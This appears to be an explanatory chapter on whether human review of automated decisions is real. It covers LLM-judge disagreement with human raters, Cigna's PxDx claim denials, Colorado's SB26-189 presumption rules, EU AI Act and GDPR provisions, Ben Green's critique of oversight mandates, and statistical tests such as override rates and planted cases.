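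Other disagreements do have a right answer, and correcting the judge makes sense when it gets that answer wrong. Databricks found that people and an LLM judge applied the same rubric differently to machine-learning work. Human raters could spot a procedure that ran but was logically unsound, while the judge often missed the flaw and was generally too polite.

One way to separate a judge's errors from differences of opinion is to compare how much the judge disagrees with people to how much people disagree with each other. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues did this for LLM judges assessing whether an answer had handled conflicting sources properly. Human reviewers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.67, but the judges agreed with them at only 0.41. The assessments were therefore partly a matter of opinion, but the judges probably made errors too.

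Netflix settles its labels by majority vote, which hides differences of opinion. Suppose 70% of qualified people would pass a certain kind of output and 30% would fail it. Two people picked at random agree on it 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A judge that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a random person 70% of the time, so it appears more reliable than the people, although it has only learned which opinion is more common. Potato can instead export the full spread of labels for each case and flag ambiguous cases.

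Such differences also affect what a blind sample measures. If one strict person grades all 200 outputs, the corrected pass rate of 70% is the rate by her standards. If the company assigns the outputs at random to a wide group of graders, the 70% is the rate the average grader would give. Either rate can be useful, but the company should know which one it has measured.

Conflicting opinions are a bigger problem for retraining. If the two developers both corrected a shared judge and the software put five random corrections into each prompt, the verdict on "#Nike" could depend on whose corrections the software picked. To avoid this, the developers could each have their own judge, or agree on one rule and write it into the rubric.

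The foundation that pays for wells can't use a separate standard for each reviewer, because all applicants deserve the same one. If half of its reviewers accept an unsigned promise from the council and half don't, the trustees should decide whether such a promise is enough. Until they do, the foundation should label these cases "unclear rule" and exclude them from both the judge's error count and the retraining data.

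## Legal tests of whether human review is real

A company can find out how often its reviewers defer to a tool by having other people judge a sample of cases blind, but a patient whose insurer sends her a refusal cannot run such a check. The insurer may have promised her a doctor's decision, but she cannot tell from the letter whether a doctor opened her file. A law that relies on human review therefore has to define review and specify who must prove that it took place.

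### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx to compare the procedure on each claim with the patient's diagnosis and flag combinations that Cigna does not cover. A doctor then signs the denials. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025).

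If reading a patient's record takes at least a minute, an average of about 1.2 seconds per claim means the doctors read the records for at most 2% of the claims. They may have read some, because a doctor who spent two minutes on one claim and signed 99 others in a batch would have the same average.

InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" in its motion to dismiss one of the lawsuits that followed. Cigna said the lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works and when the company uses it. It has also said that PxDx simply matches codes, does not use AI, and runs after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from getting care. This reply is partly persuasive, because if a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, the codes are enough to decide the claim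 and the patient's record may add nothing. But the plaintiffs complain that Cigna's policies promised a decision by a medical director whenever the question was medical necessity, and code matching would not fulfill that promise even if it were accurate.

On March 31, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed the class action to proceed. Two named plaintiffs remained after the parties agreed to dismiss a third, according to the court's *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). By late August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides then proposed to finish arguing in March 2027 over whether the plaintiffs can represent a whole class of patients, according to the court's *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which also mentions a parallel class action in Connecticut.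 Neither side has to prove what the doctors did in those 1.2 seconds until the California trial, which, according to the same filing, an earlier order set for November 30, 2027.

### Colorado presumes that the score mattered

Colorado's law on automated decisions, SB26-189, places the burden of proof on the organisation that uses the tool. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 and covers decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance, health care and public benefits when a tool's output "materially influences" them. Under the definition quoted in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the output must be more than a negligible factor and affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

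The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on November 19, 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main provisions. Rule 6.2 presumes material influence if the tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer (here the employer) reviews it before or during the decision. To rebut the presumption, the employer can show that the decision-maker analysed substantial information other than the output, had the time reasonably necessary to do so, and had the authority and expertise to reach her own conclusion. Evidence that the decision went against the output also helps.

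Suppose a recruiter, Maya, has 40 applicants for a job as a laboratory manager. A tool ranks them all, and she sees the ranking before she draws up a shortlist of six. Three of the people she rejects want to know whether the law covers their cases:

| Applicant | Tool's rank | What Maya did | Can the employer rebut the presumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 4 | Read his application, called a referee and rejected him because of what she heard | Very probably, since she used other information and went against the ranking |
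| Lena | 19 | Read her application and work sample and found too little experience | Probably, if the employer can prove that she read them |
| Tom | 31 | Saw his name on the list and never opened his application | Almost certainly not |

The presumption concerns an output about a particular person, so Maya's careful work on Omar does little to help the employer in Tom's case. This matters because a ranked list saves time mainly by letting a recruiter ignore the people at the bottom. The employer might still be able to rebut the presumption if it had rejected Tom under a fixed requirement that it applied to everyone, such as a professional licence. According to the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), an October draft of the rules accepted consistently applied cut-offs as rebuttal evidence.

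If the presumption stands, Tom must receive an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days of his rejection. He can ask for a human to review the decision, and the employer then has 45 days to finish the review. AI "may not assist" in it, and the statute requires a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision. The rules also set out when companies can decline a request for review (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

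If the employer rebuts the presumption, the law doesn't cover the tool for that decision, and the applicant has none of these rights. Whether Lena can get a second review therefore depends on Maya's. This gives an employer good reason to keep evidence of review, and Lena good reason to ask how reliable that evidence is.

### Is agreement evidence of influence?

The October draft applied the presumption only when the tool's output was consistent with the decision. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption also covers a trained reviewer who reaches the tool's conclusion independently. Crenshaw is right about the statistics. If a reviewer and the tool each judge 90% of applicants correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of applicants even if the tool has no influence on the reviewer (81% where both are right and 1% where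 both are wrong).

However, the presumption only determines who must produce the evidence. The employer has the log of what Maya opened, while Lena has a rejection letter. It seems fair to ask the side with the records to produce them, as long as an honest reviewer can meet the standard without too much paperwork.

Under the adopted rule, as Staney quotes it, a recruiter no longer has to agree with the score to trigger the presumption. Looking at it is enough, and disagreement helps to rebut the presumption. This removes the oddity Crenshaw complained of but gives employers a reason to collect overrides. A recruiter could swap a few similar candidates across the cut-off to create a record of independence, and some of those swaps would make the shortlist worse.

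The Department of Law had earlier considered a stricter standard, under which an output fell outside the law only if its effect was trivial or incidental. That version listed a judgment recorded before the reviewer could see the output, as in commit-first review, as rebuttal evidence. The department instead chose a standard under which an output can fall outside the law if other factors played a significantly larger role. Its August wording did not mention a prior judgment, but Crenshaw describes the October draft as accepting "other contemporaneous evidence", and a dated first decision ought to qualify.

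The law also leaves a gap that no record of review would reveal. The text enacted by the Colorado General Assembly excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. If a tool summarised Lena's application and left out five years of laboratory work, Maya could study the summary with great care and reject her for lack of experience. The summary would have decided the outcome without ranking or scoring anyone. (The exclusion would not help an employer whose tool also scored her.)

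The law takes effect in less than a month, but employers have some time to prepare. Staney reports that a court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to correct a violation.

California's new rules, which take effect on the same day, cover fewer tools. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. They do not cover a tool if a reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses the output along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's rebuttal has much the same requirements, but adds time. A reviewer with expertise and authority can do little without time, which the PxDx doctors apparently lacked.

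### The EU requires awareness of automation bias

The European Union's AI Act regulates how companies build the tool. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, education and access to public benefits. The provider must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and "remain aware" of automation bias. They must also be able to stop the system and to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case.

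These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that the provider is the right party to bear the duty to enable awareness of it. Automation bias occurs in the organisation that uses the tool, and psychologists have traced it to motivation and working conditions as well as to design. In the hiring example, the provider could warn Maya about automation bias and give her a button for rejecting the ranking, but her employer decides whether she has two minutes or twenty for each application. Article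 26 separately requires the employer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not mention automation bias.

There is also little reason to expect awareness to help much, since warning clinicians that a system was unreliable did not stop them from following its wrong advice about chest X-rays. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly, and they suggest that the technical standards now being drafted should refer to current research on it.

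They also point out that the duty would be hard to enforce. To prove that bias affected a decision, a regulator would have to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and for many decisions there is no ground truth to establish that. It is easier to check whether a screen has an override button, so regulators may end up checking that instead.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. The deployer generally may not act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. However, both reviewers can still defer to the system if they see its proposed match.

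### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is an older rule that already applies. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but she can then demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. European data protection authorities have long said that token human involvement, such as an employee approving whatever the computer recommends, does not exempt a decision from the rule.

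In December 2023, the Court of Justice closed another loophole in the rule. A bank had refused a woman in Germany a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied it with a score predicting whether she would repay. When she asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, the agency explained its scoring method in general terms but would not reveal how it weighted the different pieces of information. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

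The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because the bank did not know how the score worked and the agency would have no duty to give her one. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost every case.

In that reasoning, the override rate is evidence about the whole arrangement. If a bank turns down 99 of every 100 applicants with low scores, its loan officers are probably adding little. Crenshaw's objection applies here too, since careful officers could also refuse nearly everyone with a low score if the score were very accurate. But the court wanted to establish where the decision was really made, so that the applicant could demand an explanation from the company that had one. It was not deciding whether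 any officer had been careless. The same reasoning could apply to a firm that sells rankings to Maya's employer, if the employer draws strongly on them.

The United Kingdom rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act allows more automated decisions, but people affected by a significant one can still make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

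In its guidance on AI and data protection, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says reviewers must take an active part and not apply recommendations routinely. They need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and they must weigh it up, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. The regulator warns that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. By that standard, Tom's rejection was automated, while whether Lena's was depends on what Maya can show. The UK and Colorado therefore treat agreement in nearly the same way, as a reason for suspicion that records can remove.

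### Does a duty of oversight do more harm than good?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks such rules can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the evidence suggests people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, such as spotting wrong outputs. In his view, the policies therefore give false reassurance, which allows agencies to adopt flawed or controversial tools they could not otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it.

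The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls an employee in that position a "moral crumple zone", because the employee absorbs the blame and protects the technology, as the front of a car absorbs a crash and protects the driver. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, cites the idea and warns that adding a person is unlikely by itself to prevent wrongful outcomes.

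Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to show that one is suitable for the decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Much of the evidence from other fields supports Green's first step. Most bail judges, for example, made poor overrides. But there are exceptions, such as the Allegheny screeners who worked around a faulty score. These exceptions weaken a general claim that oversight fails more than they weaken Green's demand for evidence about each arrangement.

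Colorado's law could produce the effect he fears. An employer that documents Maya's work well enough no longer has to tell Lena that a tool ranked her. If the tool is bad and Maya is easily swayed by it, Lena loses that protection because the paperwork is good, even though the decision is no better.

A defender of human review can reply that it protects people even when reviewers make mistakes. Suppose 100 rejected applicants appeal to the foundation that pays for wells, and 20 of the rejections were wrong. A mediocre reviewer reverses eight of the 20 wrong rejections and eight of the 80 correct ones. The number of correct decisions stays the same, so her work has no value on the measure used for Ana and Ben. But eight villages get the wells they qualified for, and no rejected applicant is worse off. The law often treats wrongful refusals as worse than undeserved grants, and an appeal that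 can only help the applicant reflects that.

Applicants can also tell the reviewer something new, but they need to know why the tool rejected them. A cooperative that knows the reason can point to the council's letter in the annex, which the reviewer might never have found herself. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on the Colorado rules, argues that people must be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it. Even if the reviewer rejects the appeal, she has had to answer an argument, and the applicant knows whom to hold responsible.

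The reply has limits. If the foundation's budget is fixed, the eight undeserved grants take money from other villages, and adding one person to a shortlist of six means dropping another. Many people will not appeal at all. The reply also defends review on request after a refusal, while Green mainly criticizes governments that use a reviewer to justify the tool. The two positions are compatible, because a law could require evidence that a tool works acceptably without a reviewer to correct its errors, and still give everyone the tool rejects a right to human review. Proof that a person reviewed the case before the refusal should not cancel the right to a review afterwards, as it appears to under Colorado's structure.

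### Records that could prove a real review

Employers and agencies will want to know what evidence to keep to show that human review is real. A written rationale is weak proof when the tool supplies arguments that the reviewer can repeat. The obvious alternatives are override rates, time spent on each review and planted test cases, each of which can provide evidence about a different aspect of the review.

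An override rate means little without the tool's error rate. If a tool errs in a fraction *e* of cases and the reviewer catches a fraction *c* of those errors, the chance that she overrides nothing in *n* cases is (1 − *ec*)ⁿ, ignoring overrides of correct verdicts. If the tool errs in 5% of cases and she catches half of the errors, the chance of no overrides in 200 cases is 0.975²⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A reviewer with no overrides in those 200 cases is almost certainly not catching half of the errors. If the tool errs in only 0.5% of cases and she still catches half of the errors, the chance is about 61%, so an empty override log is no reason for suspicion. A regulator who set a minimum override rate would therefore penalize careful reviewers of accurate tools and encourage other reviewers to record disagreements they don't have.

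Review time is stronger evidence that a reviewer did not examine a case than that they did. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, but an application can stay open for ten minutes while the recruiter does something else. No single minimum time suits every task, because a radiologist may need only seconds for a clear mammogram, while nobody can read a forty-page grant application that fast. An organisation could instead time people who do the same work without the tool, and investigate reviews that take a small fraction of that time. It should keep the time for every case, because one long review can raise the average enough to hide a batch of unread files.

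Planted cases are the most direct test of whether a reviewer notices mistakes, provided that some have correct verdicts so that nobody can pass by rejecting everything. A fairly small number is enough to identify a reviewer who approves almost everything. Someone who misses all of 20 planted errors almost certainly catches fewer than 17% of similar errors. Small numbers are less useful for distinguishing a good reviewer from a mediocre one. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

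The planted errors have to resemble the tool's real errors, but the organisation may not know what those are. A reviewer who recognises a test will also take more care over it. A good result doesn't show for certain that a particular file was reviewed, since Maya might catch every planted error in the applications she opens and still never have opened Tom's.

To prove that someone considered Tom's application, the employer needs a record of his case. The most persuasive record would be a judgment that Maya saved before she saw the ranking, with the time and the documents she had opened. The next best would be a reason that refers to something in his application that the tool did not mention. Much of this belongs in a disagreement record anyway, but a court would also need it when the reviewer agreed with the tool, and organisations are least likely to document those cases.

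Even a complete record would prove only that a review took place. The TechDispatch defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. The Colorado, California and UK tests instead concern the reviewer's authority and competence and the information the reviewer considered. Ben, whose overrides made the foundation's decisions less accurate, could pass all three if he had the right training and kept good notes. A court can hardly test whether each reviewer improves on the tool, because that often requires knowing the correct decisions, which nobody does. An agency that chooses to rely on reviewers could test them on planted cases before putting the tool into use. The results would supply some of the evidence Green asks for.

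The results should count first as evidence about the agency. If one reviewer out of 30 misses the planted errors, she may need training or a different job, but if 25 miss them, the more likely causes are the screen, the workload or the tool's reputation. Disciplining the reviewers in that case would again blame them for the system's failures.
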